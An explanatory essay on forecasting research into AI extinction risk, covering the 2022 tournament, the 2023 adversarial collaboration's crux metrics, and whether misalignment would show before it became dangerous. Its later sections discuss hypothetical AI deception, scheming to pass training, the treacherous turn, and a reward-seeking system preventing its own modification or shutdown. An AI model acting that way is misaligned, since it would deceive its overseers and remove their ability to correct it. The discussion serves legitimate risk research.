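# Would AI misalignment be caught in time? Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree

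## The gap in the forecasts and what it would mean to catch misalignment in time

AI misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to reduce the number of open customer complaints and find that it closes complaints without resolving them. Engineers can usually correct a fault of that size. AI safety researchers worry that the unintended aims of much more capable systems could lead to irreversible harm, at worst human extinction. Nothing like that has happened before, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on people's judgement rather than past frequencies.

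In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts, was 0.38%. One possible reason for the gap is that the two groups disagree about whether people would notice a dangerous misaligned system, understand what they had noticed, and stop it before the harm became irreversible. Other possible explanations include different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive and different views of how fragile the world is.

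### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-run questions, mostly about world politics and economics. The domain experts took part because of their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, and did not need a forecasting record.

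In all, 169 people took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the two numbers were almost certainly swapped. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

A forecasting tournament normally rewards accurate forecasts, but the accuracy of a forecast about 2100 can't be checked until then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written before the tournament began, noted that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted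 the others' forecasts best earned the highest scores. The organisers also offered prizes for good written rationales, which gave participants a reason to persuade others as well as to be right.

The tournament had four stages, in which participants refined their own forecasts and debated them in teams. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to agree.

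### The size of the gap

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for three dates. "Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" includes any case where the world population falls below 5,000.

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
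| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' forecast for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their forecast for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is. Dividing the medians suggests that the experts expect about a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters a little under a fifth, which is a small difference. This calculation is rough, since medians of separate questions need not combine this way. Several teams argued for low extinction forecasts because an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the Sahara. This may well be true, but it mainly affects whether a catastrophe leads to extinction,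 and the two groups do not differ much on that.

The relative gap also shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but the ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and eight for 2100, so part of the disagreement could be about timing.

A survey after the tournament helps test whether the gap comes from doubt that advanced AI will exist. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, defining it as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably deep economic transformation. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose to 1%, from 0.225% among the same respondents, and the experts' rose to 6% from 2%. The ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six. When participants instead assumed that world output had grown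 by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Doubt about whether such systems will exist therefore accounts for some of the gap, but a factor of three to six remains. These figures are rough because fewer people answered the survey than the tournament questions, and the survey did not define "human extinction" or say that AI had to be the cause.

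These forecasts also don't measure the risk from misalignment alone, because the organisers asked about AI causing extinction or catastrophe by any route. Teams discussed militaries handing nuclear decisions to software and AI helping to create a pathogen, and either could happen with a system that does exactly what people tell it to do. The medians combine the risks from misuse, accidents and misalignment, and nobody separated them.

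### Where the groups agreed, and why they did not converge

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

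Measured as a ratio, the gap between experts and superforecasters is nearly as large for nuclear war as for AI. A reader who discussed the full results beneath the announcement quotes median forecasts for extinction by nuclear war of 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a factor of more than seven. Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the eightfold gap on AI may therefore have little to do with AI, and a theory that attributed the whole gap to beliefs about misalignment would have to explain why there is a similar one for nuclear war.

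Participants disagreed much less about the near future. When the organisers compared those most and least worried about AI, they found what they called surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. There were exceptions. Readers discussing Hadshar's post point out that the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. The general pattern still holds in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, where Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. This makes the disagreement hard to settle by waiting, because two people who expect the same things to happen by 2030 learn little about which of them is right when those things happen.

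Four months of argument hardly moved either side. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions that would not be settled soon enough to prove them wrong. A commenter on Hadshar's post quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as complaining that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as when AGI would become dangerous if it were not aligned, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Both affect whether anyone would have time to notice a problem.

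It is also unclear which group deserves more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, checked 38 short-run questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers, favour the lower forecasts. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median extinction forecasts for 2100 fell to 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. But that expert figure rests on five people, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

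The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The remaining experts' median may therefore differ from that of AI specialists at large, though these figures don't show that they were wrong.

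Even the absolute size of the numbers is uncertain. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, cautions that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events. In the institute's separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages and offered rarer events as examples. An institute employee expected the tournament participants to be less susceptible to such changes in wording, though no one had tested them. The ratio between two groups who answered the same question in the same format is probably more reliable than either group's percentage.

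### What "caught in time" requires

Suppose that an AI system able to do irreversible harm might turn out to be misaligned. For people to catch the misalignment in time, several things have to happen in order:

1. Misalignment arises. Otherwise there is nothing to catch.
2. A warning sign appears before the system is dangerous. A warning sign is any observation that should raise suspicion, from an odd test result to actual damage.
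3. Someone reads the sign correctly.
4. An adequate response arrives soon enough.

The same steps apply when a small firm hires a bookkeeper. The owner wants accurate accounts and bills paid on time. If the bookkeeper wants that too, there is no problem. But suppose he intends to steal the firm's money. He may keep perfect books until the owner gives him sole control of the bank account and then empty it in an afternoon, so she gets no warning. Or he may start small, and when the owner finds an invoice that the firm has paid twice, she blames the new software. Even if she understands what he is doing, she may still lose the money. She may leave his access in place until the end of the month because nobody else can run the payroll, and he takes the money before then. Or she may cancel his password at once without knowing that he has a second one.

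A misaligned AI could have a reason to hide its misalignment, just as a bookkeeper who steals has a reason to hide the theft if he expects to be fired. One tournament team, which Hadshar quotes, argued that a system that interfered with the source of its own reward could foresee that people would want to modify it or shut it down, and that it could protect the reward only by preventing them. On this view, a lack of warning signs is weak evidence of safety. The argument applies only to systems that can model their overseers and plan around them.

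A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on these steps. Let *m* be the chance that misalignment arises in a dangerous system. Let *s* be the chance that a sign then appears early enough, *r* the chance that someone reads it correctly once it has appeared, and *a* the chance that an adequate response follows in time once someone has understood. The chance of misalignment that nobody catches is

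*m* × (1 − *s* × *r* × *a*).

In an invented example, two people both set *m* at 20%. The first gives each of the later steps a 90% chance of going well, so people catch the misalignment about 73% of the time and the remaining risk is 5.4%. The second gives each step 99%, so people catch it about 97% of the time and the remaining risk is 0.6%. Both would agree that every step will very probably go well, but their final figures differ by a factor of nine, slightly more than the gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

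The same two totals, 5.4% and 0.6%, also result if both people give the later steps 90% and the second sets *m* at 2.2% instead of 20%. So we cannot tell from the final forecasts alone whether people disagree about detection or about how often misalignment arises. Uncaught misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if the system also had the means and a reason to do harm on that scale, and the tournament teams disagreed about both.

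Among the estimates that Hadshar lists alongside the tournament's results is one by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, who estimated some of the steps separately. He put the chance that AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars by 2070 at about 14%, and the chance of existential catastrophe by the same date at 5%. Roughly two thirds of the damaging cases therefore stop short of existential catastrophe. Presumably people stop many of them, but Carlsmith's two totals do not separate those cases from ones in which the systems simply fail. The two-thirds figure also covers only recovery after serious damage has begun, when the warning is obvious, so it does not show how often people would act on a fainter sign.

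### Which links the forecasters addressed

The tournament organisers did not ask for a probability on any of the four links, so the only record of participants' views on them is the arguments in the teams' summaries. On whether misalignment would arise, some pointed to the growth of AI safety as a field, and others replied that it was progressing more slowly than AI itself. Those who expected AI to improve itself, or to gain abilities in sudden jumps, were in effect doubting that a warning sign would come early enough. One team remarked that people might discount the threat because it sounds strange, which could lead them to misread the sign. Participants disagreed most sharply about the response. The optimists on one team thought regulation and control would develop if and when AI became a risk, while its pessimists did not seem to think regulation possible.

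The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The follow-up came closer to the chain by asking whether independent testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A "yes" would require both that a sign appears and that the testers read it correctly, so a forecast combines two links in one number. The question also concerns abilities, and a system with those abilities might still have exactly the aims its developers intended.

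Neither study appears to have included a question about the probability that people would catch misalignment in time. Any estimate is therefore an inference from the written arguments and from forecasts on related questions. The inference is weakest for how people would respond to misalignment, because forecasters have to judge governments and companies as well as AI systems.

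## How the 2023 study measured what would change each side's mind

The follow-up to the tournament ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the 22 participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast of some final outcome. The researchers mostly wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, so that people could check them long before 2100.

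The study defined the final outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI, as either human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100. The collapse would have to keep either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

### Who took part and what they did

The study had 22 participants, split evenly between "skeptics" and a "concerned" group. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and who had stood out for good rationales and a cooperative manner. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first members of this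 group, and the rest were found through a wider search.

The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between these groups doesn't represent the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in general. The median concerned participant started at 25%, while the median AI expert in the tournament had put the chance of extinction at 3%. The outcome in the 2023 study was somewhat broader than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. We can learn from the study what divides the two views, but not how common either is among experts.

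Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. As extra work, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The study therefore tested more thoroughly whether the case for concern would persuade skeptics than whether the skeptics' case would persuade concerned participants.

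Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, usually with a moderator. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls in all. Most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for forecasting questions. Each fortnight the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into questions, which participants answered in ten minutes or less. This produced 33 questions. The researchers also developed the best ideas into four fuller questions that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. From these two answers and each person's original forecast of catastrophe, the researchers calculated what that person's forecast after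 a "no" would have to be for all the forecasts to be consistent.

### What eight weeks changed

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their minds at least a little, but the skeptics' changes largely cancelled out.

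The highest estimate among the skeptics was close to the lowest in the concerned group. The two estimates were 3% and 4% at the start, and 2% and 2.4% by the end.

Some of the changes in forecasts came from the discussions, but three of the concerned participants attributed theirs to the political response to AI that spring. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum debates and the short forecasts drew attention to cases in which an AI takes control without everyone dying. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

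The researchers also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The disagreement is smaller for this outcome but, as in the tournament, still large.

The small movement in views can be judged against other adversarial collaborations, projects like this one in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, so they had fresh results to respond to, while the participants in the AI study had each other's arguments and the current news.

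### Had the participants heard the arguments?

Some readers of the 2022 results thought the two sides had failed to converge because many participants had never been properly exposed to the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected this might be true even of the AI experts, if they worked on things like robot arms. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb the topic in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

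Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who had complained about the number of questions, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with people who thought the recent advances in AI were hype. He had spent so much time on a forum where people took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people could think this.

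The researchers designed the 2023 study partly to test this objection. In a final survey, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's account of its own case with the other group's summary of it. The accounts mostly matched. Both groups said the skeptics' arguments included how hard it would be to kill everyone and how many separate things would have to go wrong, and that the arguments for concern included the difficulty of alignment and the incentives to be careless.

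Each side's summaries of the other's arguments didn't perfectly match what the other side wrote. Skeptics often credited the concerned participants with a precautionary argument, that a possible disaster deserves great caution even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants made this argument much less often themselves, perhaps because they did not think the disaster was so unlikely. The skeptics wrote that people would probably solve the problems of alignment and control, with testing and guardrails. Two concerned participants summarised this point in terms of timing, writing that the dangers would become apparent before they were critical and that people could deal with them then.

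Rosenberg and colleagues variously call their evidence against the objection "moderate" and "strong". "Moderate" seems more accurate. Someone who has spent 80 hours on a subject has very likely heard the main arguments. But being able to list an argument is only weak evidence of understanding it, and the researchers accept that a deeper understanding might take longer. A few participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. The skeptics were also people whose forecasts had stayed low in the tournament, so the group excluded anyone whom four months of argument had already persuaded.

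### Value of information

The researchers ranked the candidate cruxes by value of information (VOI), which accounts for both how much an event would change a person's forecast and how likely the event is. A very unlikely event can therefore have a low VOI even if it would change the forecast a great deal, as can a likely event that would change it little.

The measure is based on a common way of scoring forecasts, which takes the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Someone who gave an event a 20% chance scores log 0.2, or about −0.70 in base 10, if it happens, and log 0.8, or about −0.10, if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

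Now suppose that she learns something and moves from a forecast of *q* to a forecast of *p*. If *p* is the right probability, her average gain in score from having moved is

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if she doesn't move at all. VOI is the divergence she expects before she knows the answer. Let *c* be the chance she gives to a "yes", *u* her present forecast of catastrophe, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ her forecasts after a "yes" and a "no". Then

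VOI = *c* × KL(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*u*₀, *u*).

The researchers give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to 15.7%, because the average of the two forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, has to equal her current 20%.

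The divergence is 0.00797 for a "yes" and 0.00267 for a "no". Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of about 0.0045.

That number means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the VOI of a perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer would raise her forecast to 100%, a gain of 0.699, and an 80% chance that it would lower her forecast to zero, a gain of 0.097. The weighted average is 0.217, which is the maximum VOI. The VOI of her question about AI avoiding shutdown is 2.08% of that maximum.

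This was a good result by the study's standards, similar to those of the concerned group's highly ranked questions. Two percent of the maximum describes someone whose forecast will end up at either 16% or 28%, which many people would call a substantial change of mind.

### Why a low forecast leaves little room to move

The rule that determined Alice's 15.7% also sharply limits the chance that someone who starts very low can give to a large increase. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise the forecast to 1%, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the skeptic can give at most a 0.4% chance to reaching 25%, where the median concerned participant began. These limits follow from arithmetic and aren't evidence that skeptics are closed-minded.

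One skeptic began the study with a forecast of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. But someone who expects to raise a forecast should already have raised it. The participant did so, then later revised the forecast again with, by their own account, "very little in the way of logic", and ended at one in a million.

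The maximum VOI is also much smaller for a low forecast. It is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, roughly 70 times as much. A skeptic at 0.1% might give some event a 1% chance and say they would raise their forecast to 1% if it happened. That tenfold increase would be a far larger relative change than any Alice expects, yet the VOI is only about 0.00006, around a seventieth of hers. As a percentage of each person's maximum, the two are nearly equal, at 1.8% for the skeptic and 2.1% for Alice.

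The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The Kullback-Leibler measure they used still counts the second move as about nine times as large as the first, though this is less than the 30-fold difference in percentage points. Comparing raw VOI between the groups will therefore make the skeptics look harder to influence than they may be.

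The choice of measure affects the results considerably. Of the questions with an answer by 2030, the skeptics' most informative was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own estimates of the risk had halved. The concerned group's best question had about 40 times the raw value of information (VOI) of the skeptics' best question. As a percentage of the maximum VOI, it scored about twice as high, 2.43% against 1.15%.

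If we take each person's own best question instead, the order reverses, with a median of 9.53% for skeptics and 5.29% for the concerned. Skeptics apparently differ more among themselves about what would change their minds, so no single question scores well across the group. Both medians are probably somewhat too high, because the best of 37 rough answers tends to be an overestimate.

Both groups' top questions are about whether people they trust will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects evidence more than deference, because if people whose reasoning a participant respects have changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to convince them. That is sensible, but it doesn't identify what would convince them. The trust is also limited, since the median skeptic's view would not change at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

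### Value of discrimination

The answer to a question may change two people's forecasts but leave them just as far apart. The researchers therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which applies to a pair of forecasters, here called Alice and Bob. Their disagreement is the score Alice would gain by adopting Bob's forecast if he is right, plus the score Bob would gain by adopting hers if she is right. VOD is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. A question with a positive VOD is called a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, since its answer is expected to drive the pair further apart.

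In the researchers' example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60% whether it does or not. Bob puts the chances of AGI and doom at 1% each, but would raise his chance of doom to 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement starts at 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't, because Bob would then lower his chance of doom to 0.4%.

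To average these outcomes we need one probability for AGI, but Alice's and Bob's are very different, so the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the compromise is even odds, and the VOD is about 0.52. A perfect question would remove the whole 1.28, so this question's VOD is about 40% of the maximum.

Neither Alice nor Bob thinks the odds are even, though. Alice is almost certain that the disagreement will disappear. Bob is almost certain that there will be no AGI, and his own probability gives a VOD of about −0.23, so he expects the two of them to move further apart. When the study reports that a question would narrow a disagreement "in expectation", that expectation is based on a compromise between two people's probabilities and may not match what either of them expects.

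The researchers paired each of the 11 people on one side with each of the 11 on the other and reported the median across the 121 pairs. The best convergent crux, a question about whether testers would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, would reduce the disagreement by only about 5%.

### How far to trust the numbers

Because only 22 people took part, the researchers tested how much the rankings depended on who was in the sample. They drew many simulated groups of 11 at random from the actual participants and ranked the questions again each time. The concerned group's top questions mostly kept their ranks. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in only about three quarters of the draws, and the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely due to chance.

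The conditional forecasts are a more serious worry. Nobody knows whether people can accurately predict what they would believe in 2030 if some event had occurred, and people rarely get feedback on such forecasts. The researchers discarded 13 logically inconsistent answers, 2% of the total. In the ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group expected one event to make them much more worried, but when participants had an hour to think, the group's median member expected the same event to make them less worried. Some concerned participants also lowered their forecasts because of policy developments, although their group often expected policy to make little difference.

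The medians can also mislead, because they can come from different people. The concerned group's median starting forecast was 25%. Its median forecast was 9% if governments agreed to pause AI development for six months, and 21.75% if they did not. One person could not consistently hold all three forecasts, because a current forecast must lie between the two that might replace it. Likewise, a group's median VOI and its median percentage of the maximum may come from different members.

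### The Conditional Trees project

The Forecasting Research Institute was also testing another way to find informative questions, using interviews instead of debates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that estimate. The events form a tree diagram, in which each branch shows how much more or less likely later events become if the earlier one happens.

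The researchers turned the interview results into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to answer them. They then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher average percentage of the maximum value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. For later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

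For these superforecasters, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.34% of the maximum. In terms of the four steps needed to catch misalignment in time, a "yes" would mean that the response had failed despite a very obvious warning.

The second, at 3.55%, was about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The highest-scoring popular question, on whether a project to align very advanced AI would succeed, reached only 0.28%. These figures are averages over eight people, so one strong opinion can raise them a lot, and they aren't directly comparable with the medians in the 2023 study.

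Experts and superforecasters seemed to look for different signs. Both found concrete harms informative, but the experts were more interested in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The 2023 study found much the same contrast. McCaslin and colleagues point out that their experts were very worried about AI and their superforecasters were not, so the contrast could come from profession, forecasting skill or level of worry. The superforecasters also answered quickly, spending a minute or less on some forecasts.

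Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has let anyone forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators. Forecasters can also say how each indicator would change their forecast of extinction.

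## Whether misalignment would show before it became dangerous

People can act on misalignment only if they notice it while they can still stop the system. Many of the skeptics in the 2023 study expected that they would, and that developers would have time to learn by trial and error before anyone built superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. (All participants' names here are aliases that Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.)

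Put together from what several skeptics wrote, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will improve gradually, so there will be a long period in which systems are capable but could not yet overpower humanity.
2. The systems of that period will be bad at deceiving people.
3. Deception makes a system worse at its job, so training will tend to remove it.
4. Misaligned systems will therefore do visibly wrong things early on, and developers can correct the faults before they build anything stronger.

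No participant made the argument in exactly this form, and its conclusion does not depend on every premise. For example, even if deception had no drawbacks for an AI system, early systems might still be too clumsy to avoid being caught.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known reason to expect no warning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines developers who keep an AI in a confined environment and release it only if it behaves cooperatively. If a system with harmful aims understood this arrangement, it would have good reason to cooperate, since its developers would otherwise shut it down or change it. It would act on its real aims only when people could no longer stop it, a shift Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

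Developers would learn little from good behaviour in tests if most misaligned systems also behaved well in them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers think there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and that their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose three quarters of misaligned systems, a clean result lowers that chance to about 6%. If they would expose only one in ten, a clean result lowers it only to about 18%.

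Bostrom also thought that people could learn the wrong lesson from trial and error. As driverless cars and similar systems get smarter, they have fewer accidents, and people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That could be true for decades and then stop being true once a system can plan around the people who oversee it.

The skeptics' second and third premises are about deception, but Bostrom describes another kind of treacherous turn that doesn't require it. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in the ordinary sense. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception before that point, because the AI had nothing to hide.

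Stella, in the concerned group, described something similar that could happen with present methods. A system trained on human data might imitate human behaviour in situations like those it was trained on, without having anything like the human processes that produce that behaviour. In other situations, it might then do something nobody intended. Stella expected this to be the normal result, because human brains work differently from artificial neural networks.

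Skeptics have a fairly good reply to this version. A system that isn't hiding anything will probably go wrong in small ways first, because it will keep meeting unfamiliar situations, and most of those won't involve control over anything important. The reply fails only if the faulty behaviour depends on the system having a lot of power, as it does with the electrodes.

### Whether deception would be difficult or costly

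Dean, a skeptic, argued that a system short of superintelligence could not deceive humans well and that people would detect it. Dean also thought that deception uses resources and makes a system's behaviour more complicated, so a deceptive system that performs as well as an honest one is much less likely. In Dean's view, apparent power-seeking in current systems is usually just bad performance. Dean's example was a Mario-playing program that stands still because its developers defined the goal badly and doing nothing is the easiest way to meet it.

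In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a reply to Bostrom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to acquire the values people want than to fake them, because lies soon become hard to keep consistent.

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimates of AI risk Hadshar listed beside the tournament's results, examined this question in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls an AI a schemer if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such an AI would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after training ends, and judge that doing well in training is a good way to get what it wants. Carlsmith notes that a schemer also has to do extra reasoning that an honest system can skip, so training might select against scheming. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary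 methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

The extra work of deception that Dean and Goertzel describe probably hinders weak systems most. A person who can barely do the accounts will struggle to keep a second, false set, but a very good accountant may find it only a little more work. If AI systems' abilities grow faster than the effort deception takes, that effort will protect us early on but not later, although by then developers may have caught and corrected a good deal of misalignment.

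Carlsmith considers the argument that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while far fewer would make it behave well for the intended reasons. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks always fail on new data. There are vastly more ways for a network to fit its training data and fail on new data than to succeed on both, yet networks often succeed. Counting the possible outcomes is therefore little help in predicting which one training will produce.

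This seems right, but it also weakens a counting argument that the skeptics themselves favour. Several of them told Rosenberg and colleagues that an AI could have almost any goal, and that getting rid of humans would help with only a small share of possible goals.

### Could a system keep a secret through training?

Eve, another skeptic, doubted that a language model could hide its aims from the process that creates it. Developers commonly train such a model by showing it examples of good answers, using people's ratings to train a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then training the first model to score well with the second. Eve argued that even if developers chose bad examples and missed the problem at the rating stage, they could inspect a random sample of the highly rated answers and see whether the model was pursuing the wrong thing.

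Eve also argued that to deceive its developers, a model would have to influence its own training, for example by preserving information that does nothing to improve its predictions. That is a different ability from reciting facts about machine learning. Eve thought the idea that a model could keep a secret until deployment without the ability to influence its training was "fantastical".

Inspecting answers will catch a model that gives bad answers, but not one that gives good answers for the wrong reasons, which is the case that worries Bostrom and Carlsmith. Eve's condition may also be too strict. Training that rewards only a model's output has no direct effect on the aims behind it, so an unintended aim might survive because it never led to a bad answer. In 2023, neither side had much evidence on whether such an aim would survive in practice.

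Eve also brought to the forum an argument from Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex. In a famous thought experiment, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI kills everyone to get their resources. Plakhov replies that engineers don't set goals like that. A real system would more likely aim to make a lot of paper clips in a limited time at a limited cost, and beyond some point extra paper clips would earn it almost no reward. It might still steal, evade taxes and ignore safety rules until workers died, but it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

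If Plakhov is right, most misalignment will be noticeable and survivable, as trial and error requires. Wesley, in the concerned group, answered that most AI researchers who worry about extinction expect a powerful system to understand what people meant but not care, which is different from the view Plakhov attacks. Wesley also cited *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), whose mathematical results cover many kinds of agent, including some that settle for a "good enough" outcome.

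Eve was not persuaded and thought the papers Wesley had cited showed poor performance and no interesting ability to deceive. Dean added that one of them, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, was speculative and gave no evidence of actual behaviour. Wesley thought the real disagreement was whether the reasoning that leads a machine to steal differs in kind from the reasoning that would lead a much more powerful one to take control from humans. They did not reach agreement on this.

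Plakhov's argument seems to support the view that misalignment would show early, though less than Eve hoped. A machine with modest goals still has a reason to hide a theft, but because it has less reason to wait years for one decisive move, it is more likely to try something small and get caught.

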